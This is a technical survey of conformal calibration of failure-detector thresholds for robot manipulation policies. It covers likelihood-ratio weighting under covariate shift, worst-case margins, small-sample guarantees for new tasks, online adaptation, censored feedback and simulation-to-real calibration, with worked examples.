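Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this. Let X be an input that describes a rollout, such as its first camera image. The likelihood ratio w(x) is how much more probable the input x is among new successes than among calibration successes, so an input that has become twice as common has a weight of 2. For a new rollout with input x, the threshold is the smallest t for which

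total weight of the calibration successes with Mᵢ ≤ t ≥ (1 − α) × [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)].

The total on the right includes the new rollout's weight, w(x), but the left side does not, as if the rollout's score were infinitely high. If all weights are equal, the rule gives the ordinary max-conformal threshold.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that a new success then triggers an alarm with probability at most α, under three assumptions. The rollouts must be independent. Successes with the same input must have the same distribution of scores in calibration and in use, which makes the change a covariate shift. Any input that can occur in use must also have been possible in calibration. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels.

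The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see all n + 1 successful rollouts but don't know which one is new. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that rollout i is the new one is w(Xᵢ) divided by the total weight of all n + 1 rollouts, so the weighted quantile is the correct threshold for the new score.

Suppose the calibration set has nine successful rollouts, six with the object near the robot and three with it far away. In the new kitchen, the object will be far away in two-thirds of successes. Near rollouts therefore get a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, and far ones get (2/3)/(1/3) = 2.

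| Maximum score | Object | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | near | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | near | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | near | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.18 | near | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.22 | near | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | far | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.30 | near | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.35 | far | 2 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | far | 2 | 9.0 |

At a 20% target, the ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.35. With weights, a new rollout with a far object brings the total weight to 11, and 80% of that is 8.8. The running total first reaches 8.8 at a score of 0.50, so the threshold rises to 0.50. For a new rollout with a near object, the running total has to reach 7.6, which gives the same threshold.

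At a 10% target, the two kinds of rollout have different thresholds. For the near rollout, the running total of weights must reach 8.55, which again gives a threshold of 0.50. For the far rollout, it must reach 9.9, which is more than the combined weight of all nine calibration rollouts, so the threshold is infinite. This happens whenever the new rollout's weight is more than a fraction α of the total weight.

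Weighting can also lower the threshold. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains, the quantile shrinks when easier inputs become more common. If the object were near in 90% of the new successes, the weights would be 1.35 and 0.3, and the threshold at a 20% target would fall to 0.30, so the detector would catch more failures.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

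Engineers rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input gets a weight of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, and 0.2 gives 0.25. If the input is only the first image, engineers can collect new inputs by photographing the new kitchen, without running the robot.

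Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They resampled the test data to create a shift and built prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 82.2% of the time without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

Even with five variables, one of their two classifiers sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which would make its weight infinite, so they limited that classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. A camera image has many thousands of values, which give a classifier far more ways to tell two kitchens apart. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites the difficulty of obtaining likelihood ratios in high dimensions as one reason to look for another method.

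Reweighting can fail when the classifier accurately distinguishes new inputs from calibration data. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier that flagged every changed camera view. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 successful calibration rollouts a 0.01 probability of coming from the new conditions, and gives the new rollout 0.99. Each calibration rollout then has a weight of 1/99, for a total of about 1, while the new rollout has a weight of 99. The threshold is therefore infinite for any target false-alarm rate below about 99%.

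### How many rollouts are left

Unequal weights mean that the threshold depends on fewer rollouts. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the kitchen example, the effective sample size is 9²/13.5 = 6, so the nine weighted rollouts provide about as much information as six unweighted ones. The next table gives other cases.

| Weights of 100 calibration successes | Effective sample size |
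|---|---|
| All equal | 100 |
| 50 weigh 1.8 and 50 weigh 0.2 | 61 |
| 10 weigh 20 and 90 weigh 1 | 21 |
| 1 weighs 100 and 99 weigh 1 | 4 |

In the wing data, coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues saw nearly the same variation when they calibrated on unshifted data but used only as many points as the effective sample size. An engineer with 100 successes and an effective sample size of 21 should therefore expect a threshold about as unreliable as one set from 21 successes.

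The largest weight is a poorer guide than the effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example where the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Error bounds that scale with the largest weight are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. But the region must be very rare in the old data for the weights to average 1, so the effective sample size is still roughly four-fifths of the real one.

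### A new instruction has no weight

The choice of input decides whether the assumptions can hold for a robot.

| Input used for the weights | Do old and new inputs overlap? | Do successes with the same input score alike? |
|---|---|---|
| First image and instruction | Not for a new instruction | Plausibly, with the same policy and robot |
| First image only | Often, in the same room | Not if the task changes |
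| A recorded condition, such as lighting | Yes, if calibration covered it | Only if nothing else relevant changes |
| The whole rollout | Rarely | Yes, but it is known only at the end |

If the input contains both the image and the instruction, it includes everything the policy receives at the start except the arm's joint positions. For a given input, the chance of success and the scores of successful runs may well then be the same in calibration and deployment. But if the instruction "put the mushroom in the pot" never occurred in calibration, its probability there was zero, and computing the likelihood ratio would require dividing by zero.

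Replacing the words with an embedding doesn't solve this. Ten calibration instructions are ten points in the embedding space, and a new instruction is an eleventh point. A smooth classifier will still output finite weights, and may give more weight to "put the mushroom on the plate" because its wording is similar. The guarantee then depends on the assumption the engineer wanted to avoid, that similar wording means similar scores.

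Computing the weights from the images alone, without the instruction, restores the overlap between the calibration and test data. But if the table holds the same mushroom, plate and pot in both, the images barely differ, so all the weights come out near 1 and the threshold hardly changes. A rollout that ends with the mushroom on the plate is still a success for one instruction and a failure for the other, and the weights don't correct for this because they account only for changes in the images.

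Weighting works for a new mix of known tasks. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard task, the false-alarm rate rose to 14.8% when the hard task made up 80% of successes. Weights of 0.4 for easy successes and 1.6 for hard ones would bring the average false-alarm rate back to 10%. Unlike separate thresholds, weighting requires the engineer to know the new mix.

Tibshirani and colleagues also describe a case where weighting by one simple variable is enough, provided that only the distribution of that variable changes and everything else still depends on it as before. An engineer could record the light level in each calibration rollout, measure it in the new kitchen, and weight by light level alone. This is much easier than comparing images, but it corrects only for lighting.

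### Successes in calibration, a mixture afterwards

The calibration set contains only successes, while the unlabelled inputs from the new kitchen will lead to both successes and failures. Write P for the old distribution and Q for the new one. By Bayes' rule, the correct weight for a success is

Q(x | success)/P(x | success) = constant × [Q(x)/P(x)] × [Q(success | x)/P(success | x)].

If the chance of success for each input stays the same, the last factor is 1. The classifier should then compare all the old inputs, including those from failed rollouts, with all the new ones. This comparison is still correct if the new conditions halve the chance of success for every input, because a constant factor cancels. It is incorrect if they greatly reduce the chance of success for some inputs but not for others.

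Comparing only the old successes with all the new inputs also gives wrong weights. Suppose the old attempts were split evenly between near objects, where 90% succeeded, and far objects, where 30% succeeded. In the new kitchen, 80% of attempts have a far object.

| Old inputs shown to the classifier | Weight of far relative to near | Assumed share of far objects among new successes |
|---|---|---|
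| All attempts | 4 | 57% |
| Successes only | 12 | 80% |

The true share is 57%, because many of the far attempts fail. If far successes score higher than near ones, the second method sets the threshold too high, so the detector misses more failures.

Malz, Ashton and Colombo (2026) faced the same problem in *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction*. They calibrate separately on signals and noise, but their new data are an unlabelled mixture. In two tests with an artificial shift, only weights estimated by comparing all the old data with all the new data restored coverage both times. Guessing the labels of the new data first was less reliable. They present the comparison as an approximation, but it should be exact in these tests because their resampling kept each input's chance of being a signal the same.

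Malz and colleagues then calibrated on one simulated data set and tested on another, made after upgrades to the detectors and the software. Weighting reduced the errors but did not bring them down to the target, and they suspect the change was not purely a covariate shift. Moving a robot to a new kitchen is probably more like this second test.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also gives weights for label shift, where outcomes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. These weights are unnecessary when the threshold is set on successes alone.

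### The first image or the whole rollout

Weights based on the first image are available before the robot moves, so the detector can use one threshold throughout the episode. Some robot calibrations already have this form. For example, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a method for rewording instructions to help a policy. The method uses the first observation and the task description to decide whether to reword, and it calibrates that decision by outcome.

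Weights based on the first image can't correct for differences that appear only later in the rollout. If the new cupboard has a stiffer door, the first image may look the same while successful rollouts take longer and score higher. An updated policy causes the same problem.

Weights based on the whole rollout would account for these changes, since the score can be calculated from the rollout. But the threshold depends on the new rollout's own weight, which can't be calculated until the attempt is over, when an alarm is no longer useful.

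The ratios would also be extreme. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, note that ratios for whole trajectories multiply over time and can become unreliable as trajectories get longer. If each step of a rollout is just 5% more probable under the new policy than under the old one, a 200-step rollout is about 17,000 times more probable.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) tunes a limit on the ratio instead of estimating the ratio itself, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. This could suit a developer who is updating a policy, but it doesn't help when a user types a new instruction, because the developer doesn't control that change.

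### What estimated weights cost

Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. The estimated weights are exactly right for some distribution Q̂, which may differ from the true new distribution Q. In terms of false alarms, a theorem by Mittal and Gupta gives

P(false alarm) ≤ α + d(Q, Q̂),

where d is again the total variation distance. The weights must come from data that played no part in calibration.

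Mittal and Gupta's experiment used real recordings of a Franka arm. A world model predicted the image features of the next camera frame, and the score was the size of its error. They drew calibration and test data from 192 recorded steps. The calibration data favoured small movements, while the test data favoured large ones, which the model predicted less well. They set each threshold from 500 calibration draws, with a 10% target for the share of new scores above it. The table shows the actual share.

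| Distance between old and new data | No weights | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 18.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 31.0% | 8.2% | 9.2% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 45.0% | 9.1% | 16.2% | 73 |

Estimated weights kept the rate below the target even when the unweighted rate reached 45%. Under the strongest shift, capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, which makes the threshold steadier. But the cap also increased the distance between Q̂ and Q from 0.009 to 0.187, so the threshold was calibrated for the wrong conditions, and the rate rose to 16.2%.

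The conditions were close to ideal for reweighting. Every step in the test data could also occur in the calibration data, so the overlap was complete. The classifier received only the size of the movement, the one variable that caused the shift. Each score covered a single step, so there was no need to multiply ratios over a rollout.

An engineer with a real robot would not know d(Q, Q̂) either. Mittal and Gupta derive a second bound from how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. Under the strongest shift, this bound guarantees only that the rate is below 33.5%, while the actual rate was 9.1%. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) prove bounds that also allow for a change in the outcomes for a given input. On a new task, that change may be the larger of the two errors, and it cannot be detected from unlabelled images.

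### A margin for the worst case

Cauchois and colleagues choose a limit on how much could change and set the threshold for the worst case within it, instead of estimating what has changed. The method needs only the old scores and the limit.

One way to state the limit is as a maximum for the average of (w − 1)² over the old data. An engineer can't observe this average but can choose the maximum in advance.

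Call the chosen limit c. With a large calibration set, the worst-case threshold is the ordinary one for a stricter target a, which solves

a + √(c × a(1 − a)) = α.

For a 10% target, this gives the following values.

| Limit c | Stricter target a | Successes required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 7.4% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 25 |
| 1 | 0.85% | 118 |

In the earlier normal-distribution example, a shift of one standard deviation in either direction has c = 1.72. The margin then lowers the target to 0.53% and raises the threshold from 1.28 to 2.56.

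| Shift of all scores | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, worst-case | Detection, ordinary | Detection, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 0.02% | 39% | 6% |
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 76% | 29% |
| +1 | 39% | 6% | 96% | 67% |

The false-alarm rate stays below 10% in every row, but the detector misses 71% of failures if nothing changes and 94% if the scores fall.

A limit on the total variation distance is simpler and more conservative. If the distance is at most ε, the engineer calibrates for α − ε, and the threshold becomes infinite once ε reaches α, as Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. In Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X tests, the max-conformal threshold with a 50% target flagged 46% of successes on seen tasks and 79% on unseen ones. The distance must therefore have been at least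 0.33 on average, so a margin that covered it would rule out any target below 33%.

Cauchois and colleagues suggest using the calibration data to choose the limit. Their procedure searches for large groups of similar inputs with unusually high scores, then sets the margin so that the guarantee would hold within most such groups. For a robot, one such group might be the tenth of rollouts with the most distant objects. This is a sensible way to prepare for more of the hardest known conditions, but a new task can differ from the old tasks by more than the old tasks differ from each other.

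### Tests on robots

Zhao and colleagues tested worst-case margins on a simulated Franka arm that carries a box past a human inspector. Their monitor predicts whether the rest of the motion will meet requirements such as a speed limit. To create the shift, they moved the range of starting positions by 1 cm along each of two axes, and the tests included only successful placements. For one version of the monitor, they estimated a distance of 0.051 between the original and shifted distributions, which lowers a 20% error target to 14.9%.

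Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance from 800 trajectories from the shifted setting, which would be enough to calibrate on directly. They say they made the estimate only to validate the method, and that in practice the distance can be a tuning parameter. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) builds on the same approach.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adjusts a threshold during operation instead of reweighting the calibration data, using feedback on whether recent predictions were right. The method was applied to a four-legged robot and a simulated car. It needs neither weights nor a limit on the shift, but a failure detector using it would need feedback on the outcome of each attempt.

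A search up to December 2026 found no published test that applies likelihood-ratio weights or a worst-case margin to a failure detector for VLAs. Podolinsky and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all use unweighted thresholds. The closest existing tool may be the software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). It calibrates only on normal cases, much as a failure detector calibrates on successes, and can weight those cases to match new conditions.

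A natural first test would use calibration sets like those in *SAFECAST*, which mix ordinary and deliberately disturbed rollouts. In the earlier example, half the calibration successes came from disturbed scenes, and the detector caught only 52% of failures in ordinary scenes at the resulting threshold of 1.94. If only 10% of successes in deployment come from disturbed scenes, weighting ordinary rollouts by 1.8 and disturbed ones by 0.2 lowers the threshold to 1.44. The detector then catches 71% of failures in ordinary scenes. The false-alarm rate still averages 10%, but it is 33% in disturbed scenes.

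## How many rollouts of a new task are needed to reset the threshold?

If calibration never covered an instruction, the direct remedy is to run the new task and calibrate on the results. For a 10% target, nine successes give a guarantee that holds on average, and 22 give one that holds with 90% confidence. A policy that succeeds half the time needs about 18 rollouts to produce nine successes and about 44 to produce 22. An engineer with data from many other tasks needs only about five successes, but has to assume that the new task resembles the old ones in some way.

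### How far one calibration can miss

Suppose an engineer calibrates the threshold on 20 successful rollouts with a 10% false-alarm target. If the rollouts are independent and no scores tie, the share of future successes that stay below the threshold follows a Beta(19, 2) distribution. Across calibration sets, the false-alarm rate averages 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Four in five calibration sets give a rate between 2.7% and 18.1%.

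A stricter rule, which sets the threshold at the highest score from n successful rollouts, gives more certainty. The true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if none of the n scores fell in the top fraction α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1 and n = 22, this is 9.8%, so the engineer can say with 90% confidence that the rate is at most 10%. With n = 21, the probability is 10.9%, so 22 successful rollouts are the minimum for that confidence level.

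| Target | Successes for the average guarantee | Successes for 90% confidence, none above the threshold | Same, one above the threshold | Rollouts for the third column at 50% success | At 20% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 55 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 38 | 44 | 110 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 77 | 90 | 225 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 388 | 460 | 1,150 |

The rollout counts are averages. For a 90% chance of getting 22 successes from a policy that succeeds half the time, an engineer needs 53 attempts. The failed attempts can be used to estimate the detection rate. With 22 failures, an estimate of 75% has a standard error of about 9 points.

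Setting the threshold high enough to be confident about the false-alarm rate means catching fewer failures. In the earlier normal-distribution example, a threshold of 1.28 gave exactly 10% false alarms and caught 76% of failures. If the threshold is instead set at the highest score among 22 successes, it typically lies at 1.87 and catches 55%. With 100 successes, the threshold can be set with five of them above it, and the typical detection rate rises to 66%.

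The same numbers apply to testing an old threshold on a new task. If 22 successes pass without an alarm, the engineer can keep the threshold with 90% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 10%. Large drifts take fewer successes to detect. Among ten successes, three or more will trigger an alarm 82% of the time if the true false-alarm rate is 39%, but only 7% of the time if it is 10%. The engineer has to fix the number of successes in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until 22 successes in a row pass without an alarm will eventually get them, even with a bad threshold.

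### What real robots have had to work with

The Kinova tests of Podolinsky and colleagues used only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, well below these numbers and even further below what Learn-then-Test needs for a useful guarantee. Learn-then-Test tests each threshold at the strict level of 0.0025. At that level, even a threshold with no false alarms in 14 successes supports only a false-alarm target of 35% or more, and with 12 successes the minimum is 39%. A 10% target would require 57 successes without a false alarm, compared with 22 for a single threshold chosen beforehand.

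Calibrating each task separately would have been even harder. The policy succeeded in 36% of its attempts, so collecting 22 successes on an average task would take about 61 rollouts, and Podolinsky and colleagues ran only 49 or 50 per task.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful rollouts per task, the minimum for its 5% false-alarm target, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. The actual false-alarm rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10% on any one task, and a 44% chance of doing so on at least one of the four tasks. The test set has 20 more successful rollouts per task. Even if none of a task's 20 triggered an alarm, the 90% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate would be 11%.

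Ward and colleagues had even less data for their two-armed robot, which a technician more than 7,000 miles away steered through cable work in a data center. They had 14 normal runs left for calibration and testing. They split these at random into two sets of seven, set a threshold on one with a 15% target, and tested it on the other. They repeated this 32 times and averaged the thresholds.

With their main score, 87.9% of the normal test runs passed without an alarm, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points across splits. They suggest that the calibration and test runs may differ in distribution because the set is so small, but the rank argument gives almost the same result for exchangeable runs. If the threshold is the highest of seven scores, an average of 87.5% of the other seven should pass, with a standard deviation of 16 points. An engineer should therefore expect this much spread from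 seven runs, even without a change in distribution.

Some of the competing scores gave stranger results. With a measure of how smoothly the robot moves, only 64.7% of normal runs passed. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable, so the exact rank rule would average 87.5% with any score that has no ties. Chance over 32 splits can't explain a gap this large, which suggests the thresholds followed some other rule.

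Averaging over splits makes the result depend less on any one division of the data, but it doesn't make up for having only 14 runs, because the same 14 appear in every split. The rank argument also applies to each of the 32 thresholds but not to their average, which need not correspond to any rank. Ranking all 14 scores together would be simpler. At a 15% target, the threshold would be the second highest score, with a guaranteed average false-alarm rate of 13.3%. The random splits could then be used just to estimate how well the method works.

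### Shifting the scores by the first few successes

The rescaling suggested earlier for a new robot can also be used for a new task. If only the average score changes, a few successes are enough to locate it, and the old tasks can supply the spread. Let m be the average maximum score of the first k successes on the new task, and let σ be the standard deviation of successes within the old tasks. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a 10% target is

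m + 1.28σ√(1 + 1/k).

The square root allows for the error in m. An engineer who doesn't trust the old spread can also estimate σ from the new successes, but the multiplier must then be larger. It comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from few values.

| Successes on the new task (k) | Standard deviations above m, old spread | Standard deviations above m, spread estimated from the k successes |
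|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | impossible |
| 2 | 1.57 | 3.77 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.36 |

With five successes and the spread from the old tasks, the false-alarm rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Ranking needs 19 successes to get a slightly lower standard deviation, 6.5 points. Five successes are enough only if the new task has a similar spread. If its successes vary one and a half times as much, the five-success threshold gives about 20% false alarms.

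Real scores may not all shift by the same amount. On the unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the highest scores among successful rollouts rose less than the typical ones, so a threshold that moved up with the average would have been too high and missed failures. For a score s between 0 and 1, applying the formula to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, might reduce this problem.

### Correcting the prediction on other tasks

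In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) present a method that does not assume a shape for the score distribution. They developed it for classification and regression, but it can be adapted to failure detection in four steps.

1. Divide the earlier tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks.
2. On the training tasks, train a small network that sees k successes and predicts the threshold that a large sample from the same task would give.
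3. On each calibration task, let the network predict a threshold Qᵢ from k successes, and use many further successes to measure the share Fᵢ(Qᵢ + λ) that would stay at or below that threshold after adding a correction λ. Choose the smallest λ for which [F₁(Q₁ + λ) + … + F_K(Q_K + λ)]/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − α.
4. On the new task, collect k successes, predict the threshold and add λ.

The correction compensates for the network's average error and works with any predictor, including the shift formula. If the predictor ignored the new successes and always returned the same number, the method would reduce to hierarchical calibration, so it needs the same minimum of nine calibration tasks for a 10% target. With 19 calibration tasks, λ must be large enough to bring the average false-alarm rate on those tasks down to 5.3%.

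The benefit was clearest where there was too little data for ranking. Fisch and colleagues tested image classification with ten possible classes and 16 examples of each. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19 examples for 95% coverage, so it always included all ten classes. Their method included 3.8 on average and still contained the right one 95% of the time. In a task on molecular properties, it replaced infinite intervals with finite ones. For a robot's failure detector, the equivalent would be a usable threshold at a 5% target from 16 successful rollouts, where the rank rule returns infinity.

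Like hierarchical calibration, the method assumes the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, and it limits only the average over tasks. As k grows, a good predictor approaches the right threshold for each task, but by then the engineer could rank the new scores directly.

### A limit for most new tasks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, aim for a limit that holds on most new tasks rather than on average. For example, a user could ask for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on at least 90% of new tasks, with 90% confidence that the calibration data were not misleading.

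Their algorithm first sets a separate threshold for each calibration task, strict enough to hold with 95% confidence. It then treats these thresholds as a sample and picks a single threshold high enough that, with 90% confidence, at most 5% of new tasks would need a higher one. The 5% chance that a task's own threshold fails and the 5% of tasks that would need a higher one add up to the 10% of tasks on which the limit may fail. One can use a few examples from the new task to adjust the score, for instance by subtracting the average of the first successes, but the threshold stays fixed, and the adjustment has to be the same on every calibration task.

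By this calculation, these targets require at least 29 successes on each of 45 calibration tasks, or 1,305 in total. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded only 922 successes on the 218 LIBERO-X tasks, or about four per task. Because the final threshold would be the highest of the 45, one task with unusually high scores would make the detector miss failures on every other task. Subtracting each task's average first would bring the 45 thresholds closer together, so the detector would miss fewer failures.

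In Park, Lee and colleagues' experiments, the error stayed below its 10% limit at least 90% of the time for image, text and medical data. Pooled calibration and a version of Fisch and colleagues' method did not meet this stricter requirement. The experiments used 250 to 500 calibration tasks with at least 2,500 examples each, far more than a robot laboratory could record.

The theory assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. Park, Lee and colleagues defend this assumption for systems where users add new labels in no systematic pattern, though they accept that it may not hold exactly. Their medical test fit the assumption less well, since it calibrated on health surveys from 2015 to 2019 and tested on 2020. A household robot may fit it even less well, since its owner may choose new tasks partly because the old ones went well.

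### Updating during use

A robot in regular use keeps producing rollouts, so the threshold could adapt as it works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provide the standard method. It replaces the fixed target α with a working target aₜ. For a failure detector, the update after each successful rollout would be

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the rollout triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is the one that a fraction aₜ₊₁ of the calibration scores exceed. With α = 0.1 and the authors' step size γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the working target by 0.0045, which raises the threshold. A quiet success raises the target by 0.0005.

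Gibbs and Candès prove, without any assumptions about the data, that the average error after T updates differs from α by at most (max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + γ)/(γT). With these settings, starting from a₁ = 0.1, the limit is 181/T. Their proof gives a tighter limit for excess false alarms alone, because the working target can never fall below −γ. The number of false alarms can exceed 10% of the successes by at most 21, however much the scores shift.

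The guarantee applies to the long-run false-alarm rate, not to any single rollout. Suppose every success on a new task scores above all the calibration scores. The first 23 successes trigger false alarms, which pushes the working target below zero and the threshold to infinity. After a short period without alarms, the detector settles into a cycle of one false alarm followed by nine successes during which it can't raise an alarm. The detector is then worthless, even though its false-alarm rate approaches the promised 10%.

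By the 23rd false alarm, the engineer has 23 labeled successes on the new task, enough to set a new threshold by rank. A larger step, such as γ = 0.05, adjusts the threshold faster and limits the excess to at most three false alarms, but three in a row switch the detector off for the next several successes. Online updating therefore suits slow changes, such as gripper wear, better than a sudden change of task.

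Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices, which provide an outcome each day. For four stocks on which a fixed target clearly failed, the adaptive intervals had coverage near 90% when averaged over about two years of trading, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) builds on this method to monitor control systems and restates its long-run guarantee.

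Conformal policy learning, the method of Huang, Sharma and colleagues, applies a similar update to robots. It tracks the threshold q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

In one experiment, a simulated car predicts its distance to the nearest vehicle three steps ahead. When the prediction and the current q together indicate too much risk, the car switches from a fast policy to a cautious one. Training covered speeds of 20 to 30 meters per second. In tests at up to 40 meters per second, the fast policy drove for an average of 19.4 seconds before crashing or reaching the 40-second limit, and the switching policy drove for 37.8. The switching policy also drove much more slowly, averaging 23.9 meters per second instead of 35.1.

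Huang, Sharma and colleagues prove that the error rate stays near α over any sufficiently long window. They extend this to a policy whose actions affect its future data by assuming the policy can fall back on behavior with a low error rate, such as slowing down. They state that the method depends on prompt feedback. The car learns the true distance three steps later, and a legged robot learns about the terrain by walking over it. A failure detector, by contrast, gets at most one outcome per rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues leave online updates of their guarantees to future work.

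### Outcomes that an alarm hides

After an alarm in use, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over, as *SAFE* describes. Nobody then learns whether the alarm was false, meaning that the policy would have succeeded on its own. The only successes on record are therefore rollouts whose scores stayed below the threshold.

Repeatedly recalibrating on the recorded successes raises the detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose the threshold starts with a 10% false-alarm rate, and the engineer regularly resets it to the 90th percentile of the recorded successes' scores. The highest-scoring tenth of successes triggered false alarms and is missing from the record, so the first reset raises the rate to 19%. The next two raise it to 27% and 34%. The records don't show this increase because they contain no false alarms.

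Counting every alarm as false is no better, because it can make the detector miss most failures. If 40 of 100 attempts fail and the update limits alarms to 10% of the combined total of alarms and successes without an alarm, the detector can raise at most about seven alarms. Even if all of them are correct, it catches at most about one failure in six.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies the closest formal equivalent. Its example is a search tool that returns a set of documents, where the user can identify the right one only if it is in the set. Ge et al. prove that their algorithm's average performance approaches that of the best possible threshold, provided the data are independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that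 condition, which matters for a robot whose tasks keep changing.

With this kind of feedback, a failure detector should start with a high threshold. The robot then finishes most of its successful rollouts, and their scores show how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused. Starting with a low threshold gives no such information about a higher one, because the detector stops the rollouts needed to evaluate it. The extreme case is a trial period in which the detector records scores but stops nothing, while a person watches for danger. The estimate of 44 rollouts above assumes such a trial period.

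After the trial, an engineer can let a random sample of rollouts run without interruption. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) analyzes such a setting, in which the true label is revealed with a fixed probability, and gives guarantees that don't require the data to come from one distribution. Suppose the robot ignores alarms in one rollout out of five, chosen before it starts. At a 60% success rate, 100 rollouts then provide 12 successes with complete scores, and about 183 provide the 22 needed for a new threshold. With a 75% detection rate, the robot will also continue through six failures per 100 rollouts that the detector would have stopped, which may be acceptable for folding napkins but not for carrying a kettle.

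## Can simulated rollouts replace real ones for calibration?

Simulated rollouts cannot yet replace real ones for setting an alarm threshold on a real robot, but they can help train the detector. If each real rollout has a matching simulated one, they can also make a moderately large set of real rollouts more informative.

Successful real-robot rollouts are scarce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its real-robot thresholds from 10 rollouts per task, while a simulator can produce thousands overnight. An engineer could use these simulated rollouts to train the failure score, to set the threshold, or to estimate the false-alarm rate of an existing threshold. How closely the simulator has to match reality depends on how the rollouts are used.

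### A ranking can survive a gap that ruins a threshold

If real camera images raise every score by the same amount, a detector trained in simulation still scores real failures higher than real successes. But a threshold set on simulated successes may be so low that every real success triggers an alarm, as can also happen on a new task where all scores rise.

More simulated rollouts do not reduce this error, because they only remove the noise in the threshold. At a 10% target, calibrating on 19 real successes gives a false-alarm rate with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which unlimited simulated successes would eliminate. But if scores are normally distributed and real successes score 0.3 standard deviations higher than simulated ones, the simulated threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 16% every time. Simulation is therefore more accurate than 19 real successes only if the upward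 gap is below 0.3 standard deviations, and more accurate than 99 only if the gap is below about 0.15.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured both effects in one experiment, using spacecraft instead of robot arms. A network learned from rendered images to estimate a satellite's orientation, and conformal calibration on 1,000 other rendered images set a limit that 10% of its errors should exceed. On real photographs of a model satellite, 62–79% of the errors exceeded the limit under diffuse light and 85–91% under a lamp that imitates direct sun. Training transferred to real photographs much better than calibration did. Retraining the last stage of the network on rendered images cut the average error on such images from 1.03 to 0.32 radians, and 63–83% of that gain appeared on the real photographs.

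Training in simulation can fail too. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) reports that a detector using simulated joint readings relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to resolve. On a real arm, such a detector would no longer rank failures above successes, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

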